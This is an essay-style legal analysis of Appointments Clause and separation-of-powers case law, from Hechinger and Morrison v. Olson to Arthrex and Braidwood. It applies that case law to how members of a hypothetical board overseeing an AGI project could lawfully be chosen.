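| Decisions covered | Budget, bonds, regulations, master plan and chief executive | The same, plus contracts and terminal design |

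The authority now described the Board as purely advisory. The citizens' group, John Hechinger and another local resident challenged the Board again, and this time the Justice Department supported them.

The new qualifications did not name Congress, but few people outside it could meet them. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Hechinger v. Metro. Washington Airports Authority* (1994), eight of the original nine members promptly returned to the new Board. The only newcomer was a former Secretary of Transportation.

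The D.C. Circuit found another clue in the time the Board had to review a proposal, which was 30 calendar days or 10 "legislative days", whichever was longer. Legislative days excluded weekends, holidays and congressional recesses, when members of Congress would normally be away from Washington. The judges could think of no reason for this rule except the convenience of the members whom Congress expected to serve on the Board.

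White had argued that the directors could hold out for better names. The 1991 law expressly let them ask for better names, but it also gave them a strong reason not to insist. If more than four seats stayed empty after the leaders had supplied lists, the authority lost its power to make any decision subject to the Board's review. The court had little doubt that the leaders would prevail in a dispute over names. Since the directors could never choose anyone whom the leaders had not named, Congress still controlled the appointments.

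The judges relied on both this finding and the evidence that members of Congress would dominate the Board in practice, so they did not decide whether a binding list alone makes a board's members agents of Congress. Suppose that the Speaker had to list nine retired pilots with no connection to Congress, and the directors had to appoint them. The Speaker would still have selected every member, and Judge Joyce Hens Green, who heard the case at trial, considered such selection the more fundamental problem. A court that followed her would probably treat the pilots as agents of Congress. But the pilots would owe Congress nothing after their appointment, so a judge who cared most about continuing control could decide otherwise.

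### Delay as a form of control

Under *Buckley*, an agent of Congress may still give advice, so the redesigned Board's constitutionality depended on whether its recommendations were really advice.

Under the 1991 law, a proposal could take effect if the Board let its review period pass or announced that it had no recommendation. If the Board made a recommendation, the directors could adopt it and go ahead at once. If they rejected it, they had to send Congress the proposal, the recommendation and their reasons, and then wait 60 legislative days. During that time Congress could block the proposal by joint resolution, which both houses must pass and the President may veto.

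Sixty legislative days lasted at least three months and could last six. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that large airports cannot easily wait that long to adopt a budget, sign a contract or issue bonds, especially during major construction. Delays could cost millions of dollars and endanger the public. The directors would be tempted to shape every proposal to suit the Board, and the Board could hold up an urgent decision to win a concession on something unrelated. The judges did not accuse the Board of doing this, but they thought the opportunity to do it was enough.

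The authority replied that Congress influences agencies all the time, through hearings, budgets and direct contact with officials. The court agreed that this influence is enormous and lawful, but distinguished persuasion from coercion. An agency that ignores a senator's criticism may suffer for it later, but its decision still takes effect. The directors, however, could not carry out a disputed decision until the waiting period ended.

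The waiting period itself was not the problem. Many statutes contain "report-and-wait" provisions, which require an agency to send certain decisions to Congress and wait before they take effect. In *Sibbach v. Wilson* (1941), the Supreme Court approved of such a period for the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern lawsuits in federal courts. *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987) involved a similar requirement for some Labor Department regulations. These provisions comply with the rule in *Chadha* because they give Congress time to pass a new law if it dislikes a decision.

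Hechinger's side conceded that Congress could have made the authority submit all its decisions for review. But in an ordinary report-and-wait law the delay is automatic, so the agency cannot shorten it by pleasing anyone. The Board of Review could choose which decisions would wait, which gave it bargaining power. On this reasoning, Congress could make the example board's approvals of new AI models wait 60 days, but could not let a panel of its own agents choose which ones had to wait.

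An agent of Congress can sometimes cause a delay. Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, a company that loses a federal contract may complain to the Comptroller General, and the contract usually stops while he investigates, for up to 90 working days. Two other federal appeals courts upheld this, even though *Bowsher* treats the Comptroller General as an agent of Congress.

The D.C. Circuit accepted those rulings but found important differences. Under the contracting law, a disappointed bidder starts the process, whereas the Board could act whenever it liked. The Comptroller General may adjust the length of the delay only to fit the time he needs to decide the complaint, not because of his view of the purchase's wisdom. Most importantly, the purchasing agency can override the delay if it finds in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances require doing so, while the airport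 directors had no similar power.

The contracting law is therefore a possible model for inspectors chosen by congressional leaders. The inspectors' complaint might lawfully pause a project for a short, fixed time if an executive official could end the pause. A pause that only the inspectors could end would look much more like the Board of Review.

### The Appointments Clause ruling and the end of the Board

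Judge Green of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had also held that the Board violated the Appointments Clause, because its members exercised significant federal authority and the President had not appointed them. The authority argued that the Clause did not apply to an interstate agency. Green rejected this because the Supreme Court had already held that the Board's state origins did not exempt it from the separation of powers, and she saw no reason to treat the Clause differently.

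In a short discussion, she wrote that the Clause gives the appointment of inferior officers to the President alone, omitting the courts and department heads. The omission probably made no difference, since the directors of a regional airport authority are neither courts nor department heads.

The D.C. Circuit affirmed her judgment on separation-of-powers grounds and did not address the Appointments Clause. Her ruling on the Clause is therefore a trial court's opinion, which other judges may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

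Congress finally abolished the Board of Review in the Metropolitan Washington Airports Amendments Act of 1996. The Act also raised the number of directors whom the President appoints, with the Senate's consent, from one to three. The federal government thus kept a say in running the airports, but through these appointments instead of the Board.

### Seats without a vote

If members of Congress or its agents may not control a board, Congress might still want them to sit on it without control. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate had such seats on the FEC. They were ex officio members, meaning that they sat there because of their other posts, and the Court in *Buckley* had not decided whether their seats were lawful.

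The question arose after the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm paid $415,744.72 in 1988 to the association's political action committee, the fund it used to support candidates. The FEC sued, calling the payment an illegal corporate contribution, and won in the trial court. In *Federal Election Com'n v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1993), the D.C. Circuit threw out the case without deciding whether the payment was legal. It held that the FEC had no authority to sue while two agents of Congress sat on the commission.

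The court thought the presence of the Clerk and the Secretary was enough, so the association did not have to show that they had changed anyone's mind, which would have been almost impossible to prove. The court could not see why Congress would want them there "if not to exercise some influence," a passage the D.C. Circuit quoted the next year in *Hechinger*. It thought even a silent agent of Congress would send the commissioners a tacit message. The *Hechinger* judges applied this reasoning to the Board of Review, whose members could attend the directors' meetings and speak but not vote.

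This rule is strict and not obviously necessary. The commissioners already knew that Congress was watching, and a committee chair who controls their budget can probably influence them more than a silent clerk can. The best defence of the rule is that a seat on the board lets Congress's agents take part before the agency has decided anything, whereas at a hearing in Congress the agency answers for decisions it has already made.

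The ruling had little practical effect on the FEC. The agency records that it immediately reconstituted itself without the two officials and asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. The justices heard argument on the non-voting seats in October 1994, in *Federal Election Commission v. NRA Political Victory Fund*, but dismissed the case without answering the question. According to an FEC summary, the agency had needed the Solicitor General's permission to bring such a case itself. The appeals court's decision therefore stands, but the Supreme Court has never endorsed it.

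Members of Congress still sit and vote on some federal boards. The trustees of the Kennedy Center, the national arts centre in Washington, include several members of Congress who serve ex officio. In May 2025 the board changed its bylaws to take away the ex officio trustees' votes, and one of them, Representative Joyce Beatty of Ohio, sued. In *Beatty v. Trump* (2026), federal trial judge Christopher Cooper restored their votes because the Center's statute gives all trustees the same powers.

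Cooper based that decision on the statute and the law of trusts, so it does not establish that the Constitution lets members of Congress hold votes on a board with executive power. The President's appointees greatly outnumber the ex officio trustees, but that would not make the arrangement valid under the FEC ruling, in which the court objected to just two non-voting members. A constitutional challenge would probably depend on whether running a national arts centre is executive work, as managing government-owned companies was in *Springer*.

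## Selection by judges: Morrison v. Olson and its limits

Congress may let judges, but not congressional leaders, appoint inferior officers. Judges are the only appointers listed in the Appointments Clause who are outside the executive branch, so if Congress wants someone other than the President or the President's subordinates to appoint some members of a powerful board, it has to give that power to judges.

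In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the leading case, the Supreme Court upheld a law that let three judges choose prosecutors to investigate senior officials. The decision established that judges may appoint people who do executive work. But much of the Court's reasoning depended on judges' knowledge of prosecutors, so it applies poorly to most other officials.

### How the independent counsel law worked

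In 1973 President Richard Nixon forced out the special prosecutor investigating him over the Watergate scandal. Five years later Congress passed the Ethics in Government Act to keep the executive branch from controlling criminal investigations of its own leaders. The Act covered the President, the Vice President, the cabinet and certain other senior officials and campaign staff.

The process began with the Attorney General, who had 90 days to look into a credible accusation. If he found no reasonable grounds to investigate further, he notified a special court, which then had no power to appoint anyone. If he found such grounds, or the 90 days ran out without a decision, he had to ask the court to appoint an independent counsel.

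The Chief Justice picked the three judges of this court, the Special Division, for two-year terms. One had to come from the D.C. Circuit, and no two could come from the same court. They chose the counsel and defined the counsel's jurisdiction, which they could widen only if the Attorney General asked.

The counsel had nearly all the powers of the Justice Department within that jurisdiction, and the department had to suspend its own work on the matter. Only the Attorney General, acting personally, could dismiss the counsel, and only for good cause or incapacity. The justices also upheld this restriction.

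Congress also barred the three judges from taking part in any proceeding that involved the counsel during his or her time in office, or in any later one about the counsel's official acts.

The case arose from a dispute in 1982, when two House subcommittees demanded documents from the Environmental Protection Agency. A House report later accused Theodore Olson, a Justice Department official, of giving false testimony about the dispute, and accused two of his colleagues of obstructing the inquiry. The Attorney General asked for an independent counsel to investigate only Olson. The judges first appointed James McKay and, after he resigned, Alexia Morrison.

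Morrison also wanted to investigate the two colleagues, but the Attorney General refused. The Special Division ruled that it could not overrule him, so its power to appoint an independent counsel did not include the power to open a case. It did read Morrison's existing jurisdiction as wide enough for her to investigate whether Olson had conspired with the two colleagues.

All three officials then refused to obey her subpoenas, arguing that the law creating her office was unconstitutional. The Justice Department supported them and the D.C. Circuit ruled in their favor, but the Supreme Court reversed, seven to one, in an opinion by Chief Justice William Rehnquist.

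### Why the counsel counted as an inferior officer

Judges may not appoint principal officers, so Morrison's appointment was valid only if she was an inferior one. Rehnquist called the line between the two "far from clear" and did not try to draw it. He relied on four features of her job:

1. **Removal:** A higher official, the Attorney General, could dismiss her.
2. **Duties:** She investigated certain crimes and, where appropriate, prosecuted them. She could not make policy for the government, and she had to follow Justice Department policy where possible.
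3. **Jurisdiction:** The Act applied only to certain officials, and she could act only within the limits that the judges had set at the Attorney General's request.
4. **Tenure:** Her appointment had no end date, but her office existed for a single task and would end with it.

Justice Antonin Scalia, who dissented alone, thought Morrison's protection from dismissal suggested that she was not an inferior officer. The President could dismiss most principal officers at will, so she was harder to remove than a cabinet secretary. Scalia wrote that if being removable for cause made someone inferior, the President would be inferior to Congress, which can remove him by impeachment.

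Scalia also rejected the argument that the limits on the independent counsel's work made her an inferior officer. He argued that she held the full powers of the Attorney General within her field, plus the power to contest in court a claim that national security required secrecy, which the Attorney General lacked. She made no policy outside that field, but neither does any officer except the President. She had already served for more than two years, as long as many cabinet members. Her jurisdiction was narrow, but the ambassador to a country as small as Luxembourg is still a principal officer. Scalia feared that Congress could divide the Attorney General's job into small pieces and so take the choice of the country's chief law enforcement officer away from the President.

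Scalia argued that "inferior" means subordinate. Dictionaries of the 1780s also gave the meaning "lower in rank", but he thought subordination was the natural sense in a document that sets up a government. The Constitution uses the word that way when it calls the courts below the Supreme Court "inferior Courts". Morrison took orders from nobody, so in his view only the President, with the Senate's consent, could appoint her.

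Rehnquist conceded that Morrison might not be subordinate to the Attorney General, because she used her own discretion. But he reasoned that she was still "to some degree" inferior in rank and authority because the Attorney General could dismiss her. He also cited an 1898 decision in which the Court allowed officials below the President to appoint a vice-consul to do a consul's whole job temporarily, although the Clause names consuls among the officers whom the President must nominate. In 1974 the Court had also called the Watergate special prosecutor, whose powers resembled Morrison's, a "subordinate officer." Scalia replied that the executive branch could have removed that prosecutor at any time by changing a regulation.

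Scalia made the stronger argument. The majority never explained how much each feature counted or whether an officer needed all four, so its approach is hard to apply to any other job. The Court later moved towards his view in *Edmond*, where he wrote the supervision test.

### Hennen, Siebold and the incongruity test

Olson and his colleagues also argued that even if Morrison was an inferior officer, only the executive branch could appoint her, because prosecution is executive work. Lawyers call the appointment of one branch's officer by another an interbranch appointment, and the law on it began with a dispute over a court clerk.

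In *Matter of Hennen* (1839), also known as *Ex parte Hennen*, the Supreme Court reasoned that the power to appoint a clerk includes the power to dismiss one. Duncan Hennen had been clerk of the federal trial court in eastern Louisiana and, by his own account, had done the job "methodically, skilfully and uprightly." A new judge, Philip Lawrence, replaced him anyway. Hennen asked the justices to make Lawrence justify this, but they refused.

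According to Justia's summary, the justices also remarked that they believed the framers meant each officer to be appointed by the department to which the officer "most appropriately belonged," which for a clerk was the courts. If that remark were a binding rule, judges could never appoint a prosecutor or a regulator.

The Supreme Court's *Ex parte Siebold* (1880) showed that it was not. After the Civil War, Congress tried to stop fraud and violence in elections to the House of Representatives. In any city of more than 20,000 people, two citizens could ask a federal judge to have an election watched, and the judge would appoint two supervisors for each voting district. The supervisors checked the register, challenged doubtful voters and stayed with the ballot boxes until officials had counted every vote. Juries convicted several Baltimore election officials of stuffing ballot boxes or obstructing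 the supervisors in 1878. The officials argued that the law was void, partly because courts could not appoint people with purely executive duties.

The Supreme Court agreed that Congress should usually let each department choose its own officers, but it found "no absolute requirement to this effect in the Constitution." Some officers don't fit neatly into one department. A federal marshal, for example, belongs to the executive branch but spends much of his time carrying out judges' orders. The justices left the choice to Congress to avoid endless disputes, and they reinterpreted *Hennen* as advice to Congress about how to use its discretion.

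The justices also distinguished older cases in which judges had refused work that Congress gave them, such as examining the pension claims of Revolutionary War veterans under a 1792 law. Unlike that work, appointing inferior officers is a duty that the Constitution itself gives the courts when Congress asks. The justices wrote that in this case there was "no such incongruity in the duty required" as to excuse the judges from it.

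That phrase is the source of the modern incongruity test. The justices did not define "incongruity" and said only that they had found none. The only practical reason they gave was that neither the President nor a department head would have been "equally competent to the task," presumably because the posts were local and somebody had to fill them before each election.

The judges' role was also brief. Another federal court, in *In re Supervisors of Election*, noted that a court's power under this law ended once it had appointed the supervisors. The judges did not direct the supervisors' work.

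### What Morrison made of the test

Rehnquist relied on *Siebold* to reject Olson's second argument. The Clause lets Congress place the appointment of inferior officers "as they think proper," and he found nothing in its drafting history suggesting that the framers wanted to forbid interbranch appointments.

He did recognise two limits. Congress may not arrange appointments in a way that could impair a branch's constitutional functions. Nor may it give judges an appointment if there is some "incongruity" between the courts' normal functions and their duty to appoint. The Supreme Court gave several reasons why the independent counsel law passed:

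- Judges see prosecutors at work all the time, so they may be especially well qualified to choose one.
- Courts had long made similar appointments. They chose private lawyers to prosecute people for contempt of court, and they filled temporary vacancies among the US attorneys, who are the government's chief prosecutors in each district.
- Congress reasonably feared a conflict of interest if the executive branch investigated its own leaders. If Congress took the appointment away from that branch, the courts were "the most logical place to put it."
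- The three judges could not sit in any case about a counsel they had chosen.

In a footnote, Rehnquist contrasted these facts with a law that would let judges appoint officials in a field where judges have no special knowledge. His examples were the Department of Agriculture and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity and gas. He did not say outright that such a law would be invalid, and the case did not require him to decide. But the footnote is the closest the Court has come to describing an incongruous appointment, and one of its examples is a regulatory board.

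The justices also considered what judges may do after an appointment. Under Article III of the Constitution, federal courts decide cases, and Congress generally may not give them executive or administrative work. The Special Division could receive the counsel's reports, but not approve or reject them. It could close the office once the work was finished, but not dismiss a counsel during an investigation.

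Rehnquist also warned the Special Division against exceeding its authority. It had issued orders that appeared to exempt counsels from conflict-of-interest laws, and it had reportedly told one counsel to postpone part of an investigation. He wrote that such unauthorised acts risked breaking the limits of Article III. Judges who appoint an officer therefore cannot go on to manage that officer.

Congress let the independent counsel law expire in 1999, but *Morrison*'s holding on appointments still matters. Before the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the law professor Michael Dorf predicted in *The Revolving Door of U.S. Attorneys* (Dorf on Law, 2026) that the Court might abandon *Morrison*'s holding on dismissal. He argued that this would leave *Morrison*'s approval of appointments by judges untouched. That seems right, since who chooses an officer and who may dismiss one are separate questions.

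### Hobson v. Hansen: judges who chose a board

For about sixty years, federal trial judges in Washington chose every member of the city's Board of Education. Election supervisors and independent counsels, by contrast, did not sit on a board.

Congress gave the judges the job of choosing the school board in 1906. A House committee wanted the city's commissioners to choose it, but Representative Foster of Vermont proposed the judges instead. He took the idea from Philadelphia, where local judges had long named the people who ran the public schools. Opponents called his proposal a bad precedent and a breach of the separation of powers, but the House adopted it by 113 votes to 38.

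In the 1960s pupils and parents sued the board over unequal treatment in the city's schools and also argued that judges had no power to appoint its members. In *Hobson v. Hansen* (1967), a panel upheld that power by two votes to one, and Judge Fahy wrote the majority opinion.

Fahy relied mainly on Article I of the Constitution, which lets Congress govern the District of Columbia much as a state legislature governs a state. State legislatures had often told their judges to appoint local officials, including tax collectors, park commissioners and police boards, and state courts had nearly always allowed it. Fahy concluded that Congress could do the same in Washington, where federal judges also served as local judges.

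Fahy wrote that he could have stopped there, but he also found support in the Appointments Clause. He read *Siebold* to let courts appoint officers whose work is unrelated to the courts, as long as the appointment is not incongruous with what courts do. He stressed that the judges chose the board and did not run the schools. He said it would have been incongruous, even in Washington, for Congress to tell them to run the schools.

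This second ground is the one that would matter for a national board, but it is weakened by its reliance on the District's special position. Fahy cited that position when he explained why judges could choose a school board without incongruity, saying that his court's judges could accept duties that other federal judges perhaps could not. A national regulator is not part of the city's government, even if its offices are in Washington. Without the District power, *Hobson* offers only the view of two judges in a trial court, given 21 years before the Supreme Court suggested that expertise matters.

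Judge J. Skelly Wright dissented. He thought the Clause did not apply, because members of a city school board were not officers of the United States. Even if it did apply, he thought it let courts appoint only people connected with judicial work. Fahy had listed other officials whom Washington's judges appointed, such as jury commissioners and the trustees of the city's legal aid agency. Wright answered that nearly all of them helped the courts function. He warned that Fahy's reasoning would allow Congress to make a federal appeals court choose the members of a national regulatory agency.

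Wright also described how civic groups lobbied the judges for and against candidates, and how newspapers praised or attacked their choices. The board dealt with racial segregation, teacher training and how best to teach reading. To choose its members responsibly, the judges had to learn each candidate's views on such questions and begin to form their own. Wright considered these political choices, which judges have neither the training nor the democratic authority to make.

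He was equally worried about lawsuits involving the board. A lawyer might hesitate to criticise the board in front of a judge who had appointed it. Board members might hold back in court because the same judges could decline to reappoint them or, since 1957, remove them for cause. If the judges ruled for the board, the public might suspect them of protecting their own appointees.

Fahy replied that a judge who felt unable to be fair could step aside. Wright thought this proved his point, since a judge who has to step aside can't do his main job. According to Tigar's *In Defense of Skelly Wright*, every trial judge in the district was disqualified from the schools case. Wright, who normally sat on the appeals court, heard it in their place and later ruled that the school system had unconstitutionally denied black and poor children an equal education.

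Congress replaced the judge-appointed board with an elected one in 1968, so no higher court settled the disagreement between Fahy and Wright. For a national board, Wright's position now looks stronger, because the Court in *Morrison* gave weight to his two main concerns, expertise and recusal.

### Judges who sit on boards: Mistretta v. United States

Congress could give some of a board's seats to judges instead of asking judges to choose its members. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), which concerned the US Sentencing Commission.

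Congress created the commission in 1984 to write sentencing guidelines that federal judges had to follow. At least three of its seven voting members had to be federal judges. The President, not the judiciary, nominated all seven, and the Senate confirmed them. For the judges' seats, the President had to consider six names from the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body, but could pick someone else.

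Lower courts had disagreed about whether judges could do such work, and some drew on Wright's dissent in *Hobson v. Hansen*. According to vLex's entry on the case, a federal appeals court quoted the dissent in 1985 in a ruling about judges on a presidential commission on organised crime. Another repeated the quotation in *Gubiensio-Ortiz v. Kanahele* (1988), which held the Sentencing Commission unconstitutional.

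John Mistretta, who faced sentencing for a drug offence, made the same challenge and lost eight to one. The justices reasoned that judges on the commission acted as administrators and not as a court, and that no judge could be forced to serve. They pointed to a long, if controversial, history of judges taking on outside work. John Jay negotiated a treaty with Britain while he was Chief Justice, and Earl Warren led the inquiry into President Kennedy's assassination. The President's power to dismiss a judge from the commission for good cause did not threaten judicial independence, because the judge would remain on the bench.

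The Court limited what Congress could do by asking whether a particular assignment would undermine the integrity of the judicial branch. It admitted some unease about a law that reserved seats for judges, but the commission's subject reassured the majority. Judges had been sentencing criminals since the founding, so a commission on sentencing drew on what they already knew.

*Mistretta* is therefore poor support for letting judges choose a board. In 1967, Wright distinguished a judge's service on a commission, which is a personal task the judge can refuse, from a law like Washington's, which gives a whole court a permanent official duty. *Mistretta* also would not help Congress divide control of a board, because the President still picks which judges serve.

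### Would choosing AGI overseers be incongruous?

Judges could appoint the example board's members only if those members were inferior officers. On *Morrison*'s four features they probably are not, because they would make rules for an entire national project and their work would go on for years. If Congress solved this by placing them under a Senate-confirmed official, whether judges could appoint them would depend on the incongruity test.

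The most obvious difficulty is the judges' lack of relevant expertise. Deciding whether a training run is safe to start has little in common with anything judges do or watch others do. It is much closer to the work of an energy regulator, which Rehnquist gave as an example of a field outside judges' knowledge. Judges sometimes appoint technical experts, but those experts help the court decide a case. Congress could let a scientific body advise the judges on candidates, although the judges would then rely more on its judgment than on their own.

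Defenders of the plan could answer that Rehnquist's footnote does not bind later courts and that *Siebold* left the matter largely to Congress. They could add that the footnote concerns knowledge of a field, while an overseer must also be able to weigh evidence and resist pressure, and judges may be good at recognising those abilities. The argument is reasonable, but no court has accepted it for a national regulator.

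Recusal would be easier to arrange, but it could keep judges out of many cases. Companies and employees affected by the board's orders would sue, and their cases would probably reach the federal courts in Washington. If all the judges of one court chose the members, that whole court might have to step aside, as happened in the schools case. Congress could copy the Special Division and use three judges from different courts. But an independent counsel handled one matter and then left, whereas a standing board would produce disputes every year. The three judges would have to stay out of all of them, perhaps long after their terms on the panel had ended.

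The Special Division also acted only when the Attorney General asked, usually about a particular accusation. Judges who filled regular vacancies on an AGI board would face the kind of lobbying Wright described, from AI companies, safety groups and political parties. Candidates would differ over how fast the project should move and how much risk it should take, so a judge could hardly choose between them without taking a side.

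The best argument for selection by judges comes from *Morrison*. Congress let judges choose prosecutors because it did not trust the executive branch to investigate itself, and it might likewise not trust a President to oversee an AGI project that would greatly increase presidential power. A similar fear did not justify the appointments in *Buckley*, but it counted in favour of the law in *Morrison* because the Appointments Clause allows courts, but not Congress, to appoint inferior officers.

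Judges might not choose neutrally, however. Scalia asked what would happen if the panel were partisan and picked a prosecutor hostile to the administration. Judges serve for life, so voters couldn't punish anyone for a bad choice. The Special Division's design makes this more concerning, because the Chief Justice alone chose its three members. If an AGI board copied that design, the Chief Justice would indirectly control the judiciary's third of the seats.

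A court would therefore probably find it incongruous for judges to choose people who approve training runs or write safety rules. A prosecutor who investigated suspected crimes inside the project would be a much safer choice, because that job is close to the one in *Morrison*. Unlike inspectors chosen by congressional leaders, the prosecutor could also take offenders to court. But the President might still be able to dismiss the prosecutor, as the administration did in 2026 with a US attorney whom judges had appointed.

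## When a board member can be an inferior officer

Judges and department heads may appoint only inferior officers, so Congress can let them appoint a board's members only if those members are inferior officers. *Morrison*'s four features gave little guidance on who qualifies. Since 1997 the Supreme Court has asked instead how far Senate-confirmed officials control an officer's work. It has looked mainly for the power to dismiss the officer at will and the power to overturn the officer's decisions.

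### Edmond: military judges with two supervisors

The Coast Guard Court of Criminal Appeals hears appeals from courts martial. Despite its name, it is part of the executive branch, and in the 1990s its judges were officers of the Department of Transportation, which then ran the Coast Guard. The department's General Counsel had assigned two civilians to the court. Because a General Counsel is not a department head, the Secretary of Transportation adopted those assignments as his own appointments in January 1993. *Edmond v. United States* concerned six convictions that the court upheld after that date. The people convicted argued that even the Secretary could not appoint the judges, because they were principal officers.

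The judges did important work. They reviewed the most serious sentences, including death, and unlike most appeal judges they could reweigh the evidence and decide which witnesses to believe. Their posts also lacked two features that had made Morrison an inferior officer, a single task and a narrow jurisdiction. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the appointments unanimously. Justice Scalia's opinion focused instead on who supervised the judges.

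Two authorities shared supervision of the judges. The Judge Advocate General, the Coast Guard's chief legal officer, set the court's procedures and could remove a judge from it without giving a reason. He could not reverse a decision or pressure a judge over a particular case. The Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, another executive body, could reverse decisions, but it had to accept the lower judges' view of the facts if some competent evidence supported each element of the offence. Scalia thought this limited review was enough because the judges still had "no power to render a final decision on behalf of the United States" without other executive officers' permission.

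Justice David Souter agreed with the result but thought that having a superior was necessary, not sufficient, to make an officer inferior. For example, the Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, assists the Attorney General but may still be a principal officer. Souter would also have examined an officer's duties. The Court has not adopted his approach, but it would help anyone challenging a very powerful board that has only a nominal supervisor.

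### Free Enterprise Fund: an accounting board chosen by a commission

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is closer to the kind of board that Congress might want to fill by other means. Congress created it in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Every firm that audits companies listed on US stock markets must register with it, pay it a fee and follow its rules. The board inspects firms, demands documents and testimony, and can impose fines of up to $15 million or ban an accountant from the industry for life. Wilfully breaking its rules is a federal crime.

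The commissioners of the SEC appoint the five members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). At the time of *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the board's rules needed the commissioners' approval, and the commissioners could change its penalties. But they could not start or stop an individual investigation, and they could dismiss a member only for serious misconduct.

The justices voted five to four to strike down the limit on dismissal because it weakened the President's control. With the SEC then free to dismiss members at will, the majority had "no hesitation" in calling them inferior officers. The four dissenters would have kept the limit, but they agreed that the members were inferior officers. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Judge Brett Kavanaugh had argued when the case was before the D.C. Circuit that the members could not be inferior officers because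 the SEC did not effectively supervise them.

The firm also argued that the SEC could not appoint anyone because it was not a "Department" like State or the Treasury. The Supreme Court defined a department as a freestanding part of the executive branch that is not subordinate to or contained within any other part. This definition fitted early practice, since in 1792 Congress let the Postmaster General, who was not in the cabinet, appoint his deputies.

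The firm argued, as a fallback, that only the SEC's chairman could be its "Head". The justices disagreed because the commissioners hold the agency's main powers jointly and do not report to the chairman. They saw no constitutional problem with a group making appointments, since the Clause provides for courts to do so.

This definition gives Congress one lawful way to have several people choose a board's members. A commission can appoint the members of a board under it by majority vote, and Congress can limit how many commissioners come from one party, though the President still nominates the commissioners. The definition excludes the head of a bureau inside a larger department, who therefore cannot appoint officers alone. The Court has accepted a bureau head's appointments when the department head approves them.

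### Arthrex: patent judges with the final word

In 2011 Congress let companies challenge existing patents before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, part of the Patent and Trademark Office. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the board's administrative patent judges, who numbered about 250 when the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Arthrex* (2021). Panels of at least three members decide whether a patent should stand. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides United States v. Arthrex, Inc.* (2021), Senate-confirmed officials had historically decided whether inventions could be patented.

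Arthrex, a medical device company, lost some of its patent claims before one of these panels. It argued that the judges were principal officers, so the Secretary could not appoint them.

The office's Director, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, already had considerable influence over the judges. Justice Clarence Thomas listed the Director's powers in a dissent in *United States v. Arthrex, Inc.* (2021). The Director decided whether to hear a challenge and which judges would hear it. He set the office's policy and chose which rulings would bind later panels. If he disliked a result, he could convene a special panel, sit on it and have it consider whether to rehear the case. But he could not reverse a decision on his own, because the statute let only the board grant a rehearing. No one could dismiss the judges at will, either.

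The majority held that judges appointed by the Secretary could not have this unreviewable authority. SCOTUSblog's *Justices Craft Their Own Remedy for Violation of Constitution's Appointments Clause* (2021) reported that the vote was five to four on the violation and seven to two on the remedy. The Court let the Director review the judges' decisions himself and left their protection from dismissal in place. An appeals court had instead made the judges removable at will, without giving the Director a new power of review.

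Thomas objected that the justices had never struck down Congress's choice to let a department head appoint an officer. He wrote that the Constitution separates executive from judicial power but mentions no "principal-officer power" that inferior officers may not use. He pointed out that a 1793 law had let three arbitrators settle competing patent applications with no appeal to a superior. He also asked whether an ordinary prosecutor could still agree to a plea bargain without a principal officer's approval.

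These are good objections. The majority accepted that inferior officers may make some decisions without review, but gave no general rule for identifying those decisions. Still, the ruling is clear enough for a board that licenses or forbids an activity. A department head may not appoint its members if they make the government's final decision in contested cases and no superior can dismiss them at will or overturn that decision.

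### Braidwood: an independent panel with a boss

The US Preventive Services Task Force, the health panel whose members became officers in 2010, grades services such as cancer screening. Most insurers must cover services it grades A or B at no charge to the patient, and by 2025 it had given those grades to more than 40 services. Its 16 members are unpaid experts who serve four-year terms.

Braidwood Management, which runs a health centre in Texas, objected to paying for some of these services. It argued that the members were principal officers because nobody supervised them. After all, Congress had called the panel "independent" and said that its members should be free from political pressure "to the extent practicable". The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with Braidwood. The Supreme Court reversed six to three in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025). Kavanaugh, by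 then a justice, wrote the majority opinion.

Kavanaugh relied on both kinds of control. The Secretary of Health and Human Services appoints the members, and a department head who appoints an officer may ordinarily dismiss that officer at will. Congress can change this only in clear language, and the word "independent" was not clear enough. The Secretary could also block a recommendation before it took effect. The law requires at least a year between a recommendation and the duty to cover the service, and Kavanaugh read several statutes on the department's structure as giving the Secretary this power during that time.

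The decision also settled some practical points about supervision:

- The superior does not have to review every decision, as long as he or she may review any of them.
- The superior must be in the executive branch. Insurers or patients might challenge a decision in an ordinary federal court, but a judge's power to overturn it does not make the decision-maker an inferior officer.
- The superior need not be able to order a particular recommendation in the first place. The power to block one is enough.

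Kavanaugh observed that when the panel declines to recommend a service, insurers remain free to cover it or not, so the government has not regulated anyone. But when a licensing board refuses a licence, it forbids the applicant from carrying out the licensed activity, so the board's superior would probably need the power to reverse the refusal and grant the licence.

Thomas dissented again, this time joined by Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch. He mainly disputed that Congress had given the Secretary the power to appoint. The statute provided only that the director of an agency inside the department should "convene" the panel. The majority read "convene" to include appointing and then relied on a 1966 reorganisation plan to transfer that power to the Secretary. Thomas thought Congress had never clearly given a department head that power, so the default rule of presidential nomination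 and Senate consent applied. Congress would avoid this dispute over an AGI board by stating in the statute who appoints its members.

### Removal without review

Harvard Law Review's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.*, an essay on the case, credits the decision with narrowing the inquiry to removal and review. Earlier opinions had also given weight to general administrative oversight, such as setting procedures. At least one trial court has since treated the two powers as decisive, in a case about an official who decides appeals in the Department of Agriculture. But the essay finds it unclear how the powers interact, and its comparison of the cases leaves a gap:

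| | A superior can dismiss the officer at will | A superior cannot dismiss the officer at will |
|---|---|---|
| **A superior can overturn the officer's decisions** | Inferior, as in *Braidwood* | Inferior, as in *Arthrex* after the repair |
| **No superior can overturn them** | Unsettled | Appointment by a department head is invalid, as in *Arthrex* before the repair |

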